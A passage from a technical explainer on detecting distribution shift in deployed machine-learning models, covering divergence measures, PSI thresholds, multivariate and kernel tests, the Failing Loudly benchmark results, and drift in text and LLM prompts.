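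KL divergence is not symmetric. For the move to 20/60/20, KL(p‖q) is 0.250 and KL(q‖p) is 0.233. The gap is much larger when a segment nearly disappears. If a segment falls from 10% of customers to 0.1%, KL(p‖q) is 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is 0.10. KL(p‖q) averages over reference customers, a tenth of whom belong to that segment, while KL(q‖p) averages over deployment customers, almost none of whom do. KL(p‖q) is therefore more sensitive to inputs that disappear, and KL(q‖p) is more sensitive to new inputs.

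If the segment disappears completely, KL(p‖q) is infinite. This can happen in a sample even when nothing has changed. A segment with a true share of 1% has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200 customers, which makes the estimated divergence infinite. Basterrech and Woźniak (2022), in *Tracking Changes Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Continual Learning*, describe the common remedy of adding a small constant wherever a probability is zero, and warn that finer bins are more likely to be empty. The result depends on the constant. The missing segment adds 0.05 to the divergence if the constant is 0.0001, 0.09 if it is 0.000001, and 0.18 if it is one ten-billionth.

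### Jensen-Shannon divergence and the population stability index

Jensen-Shannon divergence solves the problem of empty bins by comparing each distribution with their average, r = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r).

r is positive wherever p or q is, so no ratio is infinite. The measure is symmetric and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when the distributions have no inputs in common.

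PSI adds the KL divergences in both directions:

PSI = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] log [q(x) / p(x)].

It is symmetric, but an empty bin in either sample makes it infinite. For the two moves in the example, the measures come to:

| Measure | 50/30/20 to 20/60/20 | 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.250 | 0.030 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.233 | 0.032 |
| PSI | 0.483 | 0.063 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.059 | 0.008 |

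In the move to 20/60/20, segment A contributes 0.275 to PSI and segment B contributes 0.208. In the move to 40/30/30, A contributes 0.022 and C contributes 0.041. Both A and C change by 10 points, but C contributes more because it starts from a smaller share, which makes its relative change larger.

Banks use PSI to check credit scorecards, the models that estimate an applicant's probability of default, while they wait to see which borrowers default. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, scorecards already sort attributes such as income into groups, so the bins PSI needs exist before monitoring starts. PSI also works for categories with no natural order, such as whether someone applied at a branch, online or by phone, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs an order because it compares cumulative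 distributions.

### Where the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Users usually interpret PSI with a rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, who wrote an early text on credit scoring. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one. By this rule, the move to 20/60/20 (0.48) is substantial and the move to 40/30/30 (0.06) is not. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss shifts.

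An approximation makes those rates easy to calculate. When q(x) is close to p(x), log [q(x)/p(x)] is close to [q(x) − p(x)]/p(x), so

PSI ≈ Σ [q(x) − p(x)]² / p(x).

This is Pearson's chi-square statistic, apart from a factor for sample size. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) builds on Yurdakul's work to give the distribution of all three measures when the input distribution has not changed. With m reference inputs, n deployment inputs and B bins, the estimated PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1/m + 1/n. The KL estimate is about half as large and the Jensen-Shannon estimate about an eighth as large.

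Even with no shift, then, PSI has an average of about (B − 1)(1/m + 1/n), which rises with the number of bins and falls with the sample sizes. The following table gives the value that PSI exceeds 5% of the time when nothing has changed, for samples of equal size:

| Inputs in each sample | 3 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
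| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 |

With 200 inputs in each sample and ten bins, PSI exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time when nothing has changed. With 20 bins, it exceeds 0.1 about 95% of the time and 0.25 about 16% of the time. With large samples, the rule can miss real changes. If the distribution moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 with 1,000 customers in each sample, the chance of a PSI that large without a real change is below one in six million, but the rule still classifies the move as no substantial change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also concludes that the fixed cut-offs indicate that a model needs rebuilding too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones.

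Simulation gives a threshold without the chi-square approximation. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw a sample of the same size as the deployment sample from the reference shares, compute PSI, and repeat this many times. The threshold for α = 0.05 is the value that only 5% of the simulated PSI values exceed. Their procedure treats the reference shares as exact, which is reasonable if the reference sample is far larger than the deployment sample. If the two samples are the same size, the threshold is half what it should be, and with ten bins the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 50%.

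The chi-square approximation needs enough inputs in every bin. Karasan and Hekimoğlu ask for at least five expected inputs per bin in each sample, or ten if the distribution is skewed, and recommend at least 400 inputs in the smaller sample. If some bins are too sparse, a user can merge neighbouring bins or run a permutation test.

Sample size affects power more than the choice among the three measures does. In simulations with normal data, Karasan and Hekimoğlu moved the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation. With 200 inputs in each sample, tests based on PSI and KL divergence detected the change 32% of the time and the Jensen-Shannon test 27% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, all three detected it more than 96% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon test also raised fewer false alarms in the small samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu attribute this partly to error in the chi-square approximation.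 An ordinary comparison of means would detect the same change about 70% of the time with 200 inputs. A binned test has less power against a simple change in the mean, but it can also detect changes in spread or shape.

### A large shift or a detectable one

Even a threshold adjusted for sample size does not separate large changes from trivial ones. When the share of men among 100,000 applicants rises from 50% to 50.5%, du Pisanie and colleagues get a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value of 0.15% but a PSI of only 0.0001. They therefore see some merit in rules of thumb, although the statistical case for them is weak.

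They also propose two measures of the size of a change that don't depend on the number of inputs. One is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each segment and is easy to explain without logarithms. It is 70% for the move to 20/60/20 and 90% for the move to 40/30/30. The other is an average effect size, which divides the change in each share by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the old share, and averages the results using the old shares as weights.

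The average effect size is 0.50 for the move to 20/60/20 and 0.15 for the move to 40/30/30. Based on their own numerical examples, Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The move to 40/30/30 matters by that standard but not by the PSI cut-offs. Both standards are conventions, so a user might report a p-value to show whether chance could explain the change, and the shares to show how large it is.

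### Partitioning the input space with a kdq-tree

Analysts usually compute PSI for one attribute at a time, so it can miss a change in how attributes combine. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are young and half have low incomes. In the reference period the two attributes are independent, but in deployment every young applicant has a low income and every older applicant has a high one. Both attributes still split 50/50, so both PSI values are zero. A joint table of age and income would show the change, but joint tables quickly become too large as attributes are added. Six attributes with ten bins each produce a million combinations, most of which would be empty.

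In 2006, Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, proposed a detector that uses KL divergence and handles several features at once, including categorical ones. It divides the space of inputs with a kdq-tree, which makes small cells where there are many inputs and large cells where there are few. The name combines the k-d tree, which splits the space along one feature at a time, and the quadtree, which cuts cells at their midpoints. For numerical features, the detector works as follows:

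1. Draw a box around the reference inputs and cut it in half along the first feature. Cut each half along the second feature, and so on, returning to the first feature after the last.
2. Stop cutting a cell when it contains fewer than a chosen number of inputs or reaches a minimum width.
3. Count the reference and deployment inputs in each final cell, and turn the counts into shares. Adding a small amount to every count, such as half an input, prevents empty cells from making the divergence infinite.
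4. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of shares.
5. To find the threshold, draw two samples at random, with replacement, from the reference inputs and compute the KL divergence between them. Repeat this many times, and take the value that only a fraction α of the results exceed.
6. Raise an alarm if the divergence from step 4 exceeds the threshold.

Step 5 is a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling the data. This is necessary because a divergence computed from many cells is well above zero even without a shift, averaging about 0.1 with 100 cells and 1,000 inputs in each sample. Unlike a permutation test, the bootstrap uses only reference inputs, so a program can compute the threshold before deployment and reuse it for every new sample of the same size. However, the false-alarm rate is only approximately α, because the bootstrap uses the reference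 sample in place of the unknown distribution.

After an alarm, the cells with the largest terms in the divergence show where in the input space the shares have changed.

The partition works less well with many features. Suppose a tree built on 1,000 reference inputs stops at about 30 inputs per cell. If the cuts divide the inputs evenly, the tree ends with 32 cells after five rounds of cuts. With 50 features, it never cuts along 45 of them, so a change confined to those 45 doesn't affect the expected share of inputs in each cell. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* notes that estimates based on partitions tend to perform poorly in high dimensions. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) point out in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* that tests using KL divergence also need large samples for reliable decisions. A user may therefore have to wait for enough deployment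 inputs before each test.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates

Distances between inputs can replace the cells. If an input's nearest neighbours are close, the density around it is high, and if they are far away, the density is low. To estimate KL(p‖q), take each reference input xᵢ and measure two distances: ρᵢ, to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference inputs, and νᵢ, to its k-th nearest neighbour among the deployment inputs. If νᵢ is much larger than ρᵢ, inputs like xᵢ have become rarer. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the log ratio of the densities at xᵢ is approximately d log(νᵢ/ρᵢ), plus a correction for the sample sizes. Averaging over the m reference inputs, with n deployment inputs, gives

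KL(p‖q) ≈ (d/m) Σᵢ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log [n/(m − 1)].

In the kernel example, the reference sample is {0, 0.5, 1} and the deployment sample is {2, 2.5, 3}. With k = 1, each reference number is 0.5 from its nearest neighbor in the reference sample, and the nearest deployment numbers are 2, 1.5 and 1 away. Dividing these distances by 0.5 gives ratios of 4, 3 and 2, and the average of their logs is 1.06. Adding log(3/2) = 0.41 gives an estimate of 1.46. The estimate is finite even though the samples don't overlap. A permutation test can provide the threshold, as it does for MMD.

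The method needs no bins, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't suit categories or rounded numbers, because duplicate inputs make distances zero and their logs infinite. The factor d also magnifies errors. With 100 features, an average error of 1% in the distance ratios changes the estimate by about 1, which is more than the divergence in many real shifts.

Kurt and colleagues use nearest neighbours to score individual inputs without estimating a divergence. They split the reference inputs into two parts. For each input in one part, they add up the distances to its k nearest neighbours in the other, which shows how large this sum normally is. They then compute the same sum for each new input. The share of reference inputs with a larger sum serves as a p-value, and small p-values count as evidence of a change. A running total of this evidence, similar to the CUSUM method for data streams,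 can reveal a small shift that persists. The total increases only when inputs are unusually far from the reference data. If deployment inputs crowd into an area where reference inputs were already dense, the distances shrink and no evidence accumulates.

### Comparing log-likelihoods between windows

Another way to handle many features is to reduce each input to one number, its log-likelihood under the reference distribution:

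L(x) = log p(x).

In practice p is unknown, so the user first fits a density model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to training inputs. The detector then computes L for every input in a past window and a recent window. It compares the two sets of values with a one-dimensional test, such as a t-test for a change in the mean. An early example is the density test from *Statistical Change Detection for Multi-Dimensional Data* (2007), which had substantially more power than two existing methods in the paper's experiments.

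Some large shifts leave the distribution of L unchanged. Suppose the reference inputs form two equally common groups, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. In deployment, the group at −5 disappears. The groups are mirror images, so the remaining inputs have the same distribution of L as before. The detector has no power against this shift, but a kdq-tree or an MMD test would detect it easily.

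### Why detection gets harder with more dimensions

In *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied how log-likelihood detectors perform as the number of features d grows. They measured the size of a change by the symmetric KL divergence, J = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), the continuous version of PSI. For a fixed J, changes become harder to detect as d grows, an effect they call detectability loss.

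The argument compares the change in the average of L with the amount that L varies from one input to the next. They consider changes in which q is a shifted or rotated copy of p. Moving or rotating a distribution doesn't change how spread out it is, so the average of log q under q equals the average of log p under p. Therefore

E_p log p(x) − E_q log p(x) = E_q log q(x) − E_q log p(x) = KL(q‖p).

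The left side is the drop in average log-likelihood. The right side is at most J, so the drop is also at most J, regardless of the number of features.

The variation of L, by contrast, grows with d. For a Gaussian p with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

L(x) = constant − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The quadratic expression is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. It has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom and a variance of 2d. Multiplying by ½ divides the variance by 4, so L has variance d/2. Alippi and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared drop divided by the sum of the variances of L before and after the change. The sum is at least d/2, so

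signal-to-noise ratio ≤ J² / (d/2) = 2J²/d.

With J fixed, this limit falls in proportion to 1/d.

For example, suppose the mean of one feature rises by one standard deviation, and the other features are independent of it and unchanged. Then J = 1 for any d, the average log-likelihood drops by ½, and the variances of L before and after are d/2 and d/2 + 1. For a one-sided t-test at α = 0.05 to reach 80% power, each window needs about 25(d + 1) inputs, or about 50 with one feature, 270 with ten and 2,500 with a hundred. A user who knew which feature to check could compare its means directly and would need about 13 inputs per window, however many other features there were. The log-likelihood test needs more because it reduces each input to its log-likelihood, which does not record the direction in which the input differs from the average.

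Alippi and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated and real data. They compared windows of 500 inputs using a one-sided t-test and the Lepage test, which responds to changes in either the average or the spread. On Gaussian data with J = 1, both tests lost substantial power as the number of features rose from 1 to 128, even when the detector used the true density. Estimating the density from training data reduced power further, especially when the training set stayed at 100 inputs regardless of the number of features.

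The real data were laboratory measurements of white wines, with 11 features, and measurements from a particle physics experiment, with 50. Alippi and colleagues selected features at random, introduced artificial changes with J close to 1, and repeated the procedure 5,000 times for each number of features. With one Gaussian feature, a change of this size is a large shift of a full standard deviation. Even so, the power of both tests had almost halved at about ten features.

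Power falls faster in these experiments on real data than in the simple calculation above, which gives a t-test about 96% power with ten features and windows of 500. That calculation assumes Gaussian data and a known density, while the detector in the experiments had to approximate an unknown density with a mixture of Gaussians.

Detectability loss depends on J staying constant as features are added. If the features are independent and each new one shifts by the same amount as the others, J grows in proportion to d and detection gets easier, as it does for kernel tests when the shift affects all features. The loss matters most when a monitor tracks many features but only a few are likely to change.

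Densities are hard to estimate when the inputs have many features. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, avoid this by training a separate model on reference data to predict or reconstruct each input. They monitor this model's errors, which can be computed without labels because the model predicts the inputs themselves. The average or variance of these errors should rise when the inputs change, but Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos acknowledge that their statistics cannot detect a change that makes the inputs easier to predict.

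### Kernel tests based on f-divergences

KL divergence can also serve as the basis of a kernel test. It belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

Like MMD, every f-divergence is the maximum of an expression over a set of functions g. For KL divergence,

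KL(p‖q) = max over g of [E_p g(x) − E_q exp(g(x) − 1)],

and the maximum occurs at g(x) = 1 + log [p(x)/q(x)]. As with MMD, an estimate from finite samples requires limits on g, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* sets them with kernels. Its method uses part of the data to estimate a smooth version of the ratio p(x)/q(x), derives g from this estimate, and averages the expression over the rest of the data. A permutation test sets the threshold. Because most f-divergences are not symmetric, a user can compute the divergence in both directions and take the average or the larger value.

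The experiments also included KALE, a test based on KL divergence, and DrMMD, a test based on the chi-square divergence. Both include the penalty for large or jagged functions directly in the maximization. DrMMD is equivalent to MMD with a modified kernel. The modification resembles the spectral regularization described earlier, which raises the relative weight of fine patterns.

Whether these tests have more power than MMD depends on the shape of the difference. MMD had the highest power in an experiment that compared uniform data in one and two dimensions with data whose density had smooth waves, using 500 inputs per sample. DrMMD had more power than MMD on a particle physics benchmark, in which the reference distribution of energies decays exponentially and the alternative has a very narrow bump at an energy of 4. This was true at every bump size, and MMD's power was low when the bump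 was small. With the smallest bump, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten events within two standard deviations of the bump's centre, where the reference distribution would produce fewer than one. This bump moves only about 1% of the probability, but the density ratio inside it is high. In a drift test, a comparable difference might be a new fraud scheme in which all the payments are for nearly the same amount.

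KALE was less reliable. It detected small bumps well, but its power levelled off as the bump grew. On ten-dimensional data from image classifiers trained in different ways, DrMMD and MMD detected a difference in every run. KALE never detected one in most comparisons, and in the rest it did so in at most half of the runs.

A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can combine tests based on several divergences. The combined test, f-Agg, adjusts its cut-offs the way MMDAgg does. On the smooth waves, where MMD was best, f-Agg came second and lost little power.

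## Choosing what to feed the test and how much data to collect

A drift test can compare inputs in several forms. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a list of 3,072 numbers. A user can test these numbers one at a time, compress them to a few dozen, or replace them with the deployed model's class probabilities. Every form except the full list discards some information, and a test has no power against a shift that affects only what was discarded. Keeping everything also reduces power, because features that haven't changed add noise, as happens with kernel tests and log-likelihood detectors. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared the main options on images, and other researchers have since used its experiments as a benchmark.

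### Testing each feature separately

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of inputs at or below z in each sample. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of reference payments are at or below €20 but only 35% of recent payments are, the gap at €20 is 0.15. With m reference inputs and n deployment inputs, both reasonably large, the test reports a difference when the largest gap exceeds about

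√(½ ln(2/α)) × √(1/m + 1/n).

With 1,000 inputs in each sample and α = 0.05, this threshold is 0.061. The test doesn't require choosing bins or a bandwidth. For categorical data, a chi-squared test on the counts replaces it.

Running the test on many features raises the overall false-alarm rate, just as trying many bandwidths does. Under the Bonferroni correction, a test on K features reports a shift if any p-value is at or below α/K. The chance of any false alarm is then at most K × α/K = α, whether or not the features depend on each other. If they are strongly correlated, the actual false-alarm rate is well below α, and the test loses power.

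Correcting for tests on 3,072 pixels lowers the cut-off for each p-value to 0.000016, but with 1,000 inputs in each sample, the gap needed for detection rises only from 0.061 to 0.108. Detecting a given gap in one particular feature takes about three times as many inputs as it would if that feature were the only one tested.

Whether separate tests have more power than a kernel test depends on how many features the shift affects. In the earlier example, where one feature moved by half a standard deviation, MMD needed about 300 inputs in each sample with 100 features and about 2,800 with 10,000. By a rough calculation, KS tests with a Bonferroni correction also need about 300 with 100 features, but fewer than 500 with 10,000. If all 100 features instead move by a tenth of a standard deviation, MMD adds up the small changes and needs only about 70 inputs, while the KS tests need several hundred.

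Like PSI computed for one attribute at a time, separate KS tests cannot detect a change in how features combine. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income and spending, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the reference period their correlation is 0.8, and in deployment it is 0. The table shows what a KS test could find, given unlimited data:

| Quantity tested | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after | Largest gap |
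|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spending | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income plus spending | 1.90 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| Spending minus income | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

Testing income and spending separately will raise an alarm no more often than the tests' false-alarm rate, however many applicants the bank sees. But the change in applicants could matter to a lender. Before it, fewer than 1 in 10,000 had income at least one standard deviation below average and spending at least one standard deviation above average. Afterwards, about 1 in 40 do. A KS test on spending minus income would detect the change more than 90% of the time with 200 applicants in each sample. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study from the online retailer Trendyol, that any test of one feature at a time misses changes in how features relate to each other if each feature's own distribution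 stays the same.

A user who knows which combinations of features matter can add them as extra features. Columns such as customer numbers and timestamps should stay out of the test because, on Trendyol's data, columns that behaved like identifiers made the KS test raise an alarm every time.

### Compressing the inputs

Random projection replaces the original features with a smaller number of randomly weighted sums. Most of these sums mix income with spending, so they respond to the change in correlation. With thousands of features, however, a change in one of them makes up only a small part of any sum. Rabanser and colleagues used a sparse version, in which most weights are zero, to save memory and computing time.

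Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the sums so that the first captures as much of the variance in the data as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. However, high variance in the reference data doesn't indicate where a shift will occur. In the bank example, the first component is proportional to income plus spending and has 90% of the variance, but the second, proportional to spending minus income, changes most. A user who keeps only the first component needs about seven times as many applicants to detect the shift. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which captured roughly 80% of the variance in one of their image datasets.

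An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input to a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. The list serves as the representation. It can capture curved patterns that PCA misses, but it may drop details that contribute little to the reconstruction. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, which works like a nonlinear random projection.

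An embedding is a list of numbers that a network trained for another task computes from the input, usually just before its final layer. Two photographs of dogs may have similar embeddings even if none of their pixels match. This makes embeddings useful for detecting changes in what images or texts are about. But they may not reflect a change in a property that wasn't useful for the task the network was trained on.

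### Using the model's own outputs

A classifier already reduces each input to a few probabilities, one per class. These outputs require no extra computation, and they depend only on aspects of the input that the model uses.

Under label shift, there is also a mathematical argument for testing them, which Rabanser and colleagues take from earlier work by Lipton and others. In the pneumonia example, 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of others cough. If a model predicts pneumonia whenever a patient coughs, and a share s of patients have it, the share of positive predictions is

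0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

Because P(X|Y) is fixed, P(X) can change only if s does, and any change in s changes the predictions. With several classes, the argument holds only if no two mixes of true classes produce the same mix of predictions. That requires an invertible confusion matrix (the table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class).

There is no such guarantee for other kinds of shift. If a fraud model ignores the currency of a payment, its scores may not change when customers start paying in a new currency. That avoids a needless alarm if the new currency makes no difference to fraud, but if it attracts a new kind of fraud that the model scores as safe, a test on the model's outputs misses a harmful shift.

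Testing a model's outputs also restricts the choice of reference sample. Models tend to be more confident on their own training inputs than on new ones, so comparing outputs on training data with outputs in deployment can raise an alarm even if the inputs haven't shifted. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their representations on training data but used separate validation data as the reference sample. The same precaution suits any representation fitted to data.

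### The Failing Loudly experiments

Rabanser and colleagues used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They altered the test images by adding random noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging the images, or by removing images of one class. They also made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier err. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and some came in three strengths. The samples from the altered data contained between 10 and 10,000 images, although the kernel tests stopped at 1,000 because of the computation they require.

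Every test used α = 0.05, and the researchers repeated each case on five random splits of the data. The following table gives the share of simulated shifts that a selection of the methods detected:

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections | KS | 27% | 55% | 68% |
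| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Class probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |

KS tests on a pre-trained classifier's class probabilities did best overall. At 1,000 images, they detected 70% of the shifts, against 61% for the best kernel test. Keeping only the predicted class lowered detection to 46%, so the classifier's confidence carried much of the information. The advantage also depended on the test, because MMD on the same probabilities detected only 50%. It shrank with more data, and at 10,000 images an untrained autoencoder came within two points.

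Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests, even with the heavy Bonferroni correction, performed about as well as kernel tests. Many of their simulated shifts, such as added noise, change individual pixels as well as the relations between them. A benchmark of only changes in correlation would have ranked the methods differently.

The averages also hide large differences between shifts. With 1,000 images, KS tests on class probabilities detected the strongest noise 87% of the time and the weakest 10% of the time. They detected adversarial changes 83% of the time, but the removal of images from one class only 40% of the time. A monitoring team should therefore give more weight to results for the shifts it is concerned about than to the overall ranking.

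### What the 2026 reproduction adds

Pullu and colleagues reran three of these methods: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not rerun the tests on classifier outputs, so their reproduction supports the older figures for the simpler methods but does not test the main finding.

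It does show that the sample size needed depends strongly on the share of inputs affected. When every image contained added noise, the median p-value of the KS tests on pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 or more images. This took 200 images when half were noisy and 10,000 when a tenth were. MMD needed 1,000 images even when all were noisy, and it did not reach 0.05 at that sample size for the smaller shares.

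The number of inputs needed to detect a change is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is the fraction of inputs that changed. The gap between the two cumulative distributions at any value is f times what it would be if every input had changed, and the noise in that gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Starting from 50 images at 100%, this predicts 200 at 50% and 5,000 at 10%. The results fit these predictions, since the experiment tested no sizes between 1,000 and 10,000. Detecting a fault that affects 1% of inputs would take about 10,000 times as many inputs as detecting one that affects all of them. The same scaling applies approximately to MMD, because mixing in unchanged inputs multiplies MMD by f.

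If a problem affects only a small group, such as customers who use one version of an app, testing that group separately keeps data from everyone else from diluting the change. The user has to know which groups to test, and the additional tests need their own correction for multiple comparisons.

Whether a test detects adversarial changes can depend heavily on the representation it uses. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 15 comparisons per method, MMD detected an adversarial shift once (7%) and the two KS methods detected none. Pullu and colleagues explain that these changes push images across the classifier's decision boundary while barely affecting the distribution of each pixel. The classifier's outputs do change, which helps explain the 83% detection rate that Rabanser and colleagues reported for tests on class probabilities, although that figure averages MNIST and CIFAR-10.

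Statistics designed for these attacks do better still. In *USAD* (2026), two such statistics detected every batch of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They flagged fewer than 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs of the same classes. The attack was different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for raw pixels, but they show that small samples can be enough when the representation suits the shift.

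### How window size affects detection

In deployment, users often collect inputs in windows and test each window against the reference sample. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) examined very small windows, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, using only classes that the collections shared. The shift, which was detectable in principle, reduced the accuracy of one classifier, a ResNet-18 network, from 98% on held-out images from the first collection to 84% on one of the others.

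They took embeddings from just before the classification layer and tested them in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, using tests from two software libraries, Seldon's Alibi-Detect and NannyML. Detection generally improved as windows grew, but by very different amounts. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which uses the squared gaps between cumulative distributions at all values instead of the largest gap, often detected the shift even with 16 images. NannyML's test of the Hellinger distance, which compares the share of data in each bin, had a low detection rate in small windows. Results for the same test also varied between classifiers and target collections.

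The KS formula helps show why windows of this size are difficult. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 numbers. With a Bonferroni correction and a large reference sample, a window of 16 images triggers an alarm only if the KS gap for at least one of those numbers exceeds roughly 0.55. For a normally distributed feature, that is a mean shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. A window of 64 requires a gap of about 0.28, or a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations.

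The detection rate in this comparison is the share of shifted windows that trigger an alarm. This rate is hard to judge without the alarm rate on unshifted windows, because a detector that always raises an alarm would score 100%. Anyone choosing between libraries should measure both rates on their own data, especially if the libraries set thresholds differently.

Larger windows also take longer to fill, and Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings because it depends on the application. Scoring each image individually avoids the wait, but it doesn't combine weak signals from many images as a window can. The six single-image methods they tried on the same shift separated shifted from ordinary images only moderately, with scores of 0.71 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

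### Testing text and prompts

The benchmark experiments used images, and Rabanser and colleagues left natural language for future work. In an early application from Amazon, Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, 2023) converted customers' sentences into embeddings with the language model BERT and compared them using MMD. They also tested four text encoders on news articles and reviews by moving the share of one class away from 50%. All four responded, and the larger models and those designed to represent whole sentences tended to respond to smaller changes.

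Their method first averages the embeddings in each small batch, which hides some differences between individual texts. If half of a batch moves in one direction and the other half moves equally far in the opposite direction, the average stays the same. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, warns more generally that a monitor that tracks only means and covariances can miss differences between distributions. Points spread over a disk, for example, can have the same mean and covariance as points confined to a ring.

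Kaleche recommends a kernel test whose bandwidth matches the size of the feature that changes. In experiments with windows of 200 embeddings, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times that size, but the ratio varied considerably between runs. When an adversary altered the data to evade the mean, the covariance and two other statistics, only the kernel test with a matched bandwidth detected the change. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, who created the changes artificially. The advice is consistent with the general theory of MMD, and a user who can't guess the right size can combine several bandwidths.

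Prompts to large language models shift in practice. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from different months, user groups and locations, all drawn from a public collection of a million conversations. One of their measures was MAUVE, which groups embeddings into clusters and compares the clusters' shares of the two samples using information-theoretic divergences. It is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. MAUVE averaged 0.96 for random pairs of samples, 0.61 for different user groups, 0.54 for different months and 0.05 for different locations.

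Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was much closer to its value for random pairs. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were trained on so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict. A representation based on a model's uncertainty, which worked well for image classifiers, can therefore be a poor choice for language models.

These figures describe the size of a shift but are not a test. The random pairs show roughly what no shift looks like, and the same approach works for any distance without a known threshold. The figure for locations also needs some caution because a few heavy users may supply many of the prompts from one city. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent slight variations of the same template, so their prompts are not independent.

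The same methods can help detect misuse. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests the sentence embeddings of windows of queries for signs that someone is trying to copy a language model. Each query can look ordinary on its own, so the detector examines the whole window. It sets its threshold using normal traffic.

Sometimes the monitoring team isn't allowed to read the text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for a chat service with hundreds of millions of users. The system compares production traffic with the data that the company uses to evaluate the service. Inside a protected environment, a language model labels each request with descriptors such as its purpose, style and subject, and the system adds others such as the number of words.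 Only these 21 descriptors leave the environment. For each one, the system compares how often each value occurs in the two datasets, using a distance derived from Jensen-Shannon divergence.

It then converts the distance into a score:

alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling the shares,

with negative values set to zero. If production traffic splits 50/30/20 among three categories and the evaluation data split 40/30/30, the score is 0.35. Despite the shuffling, this is not a permutation test. The system shuffles the shares among categories, while a permutation test shuffles inputs between samples. The score therefore shows how well two distributions match, but has no false-alarm rate and takes no account of sample size.

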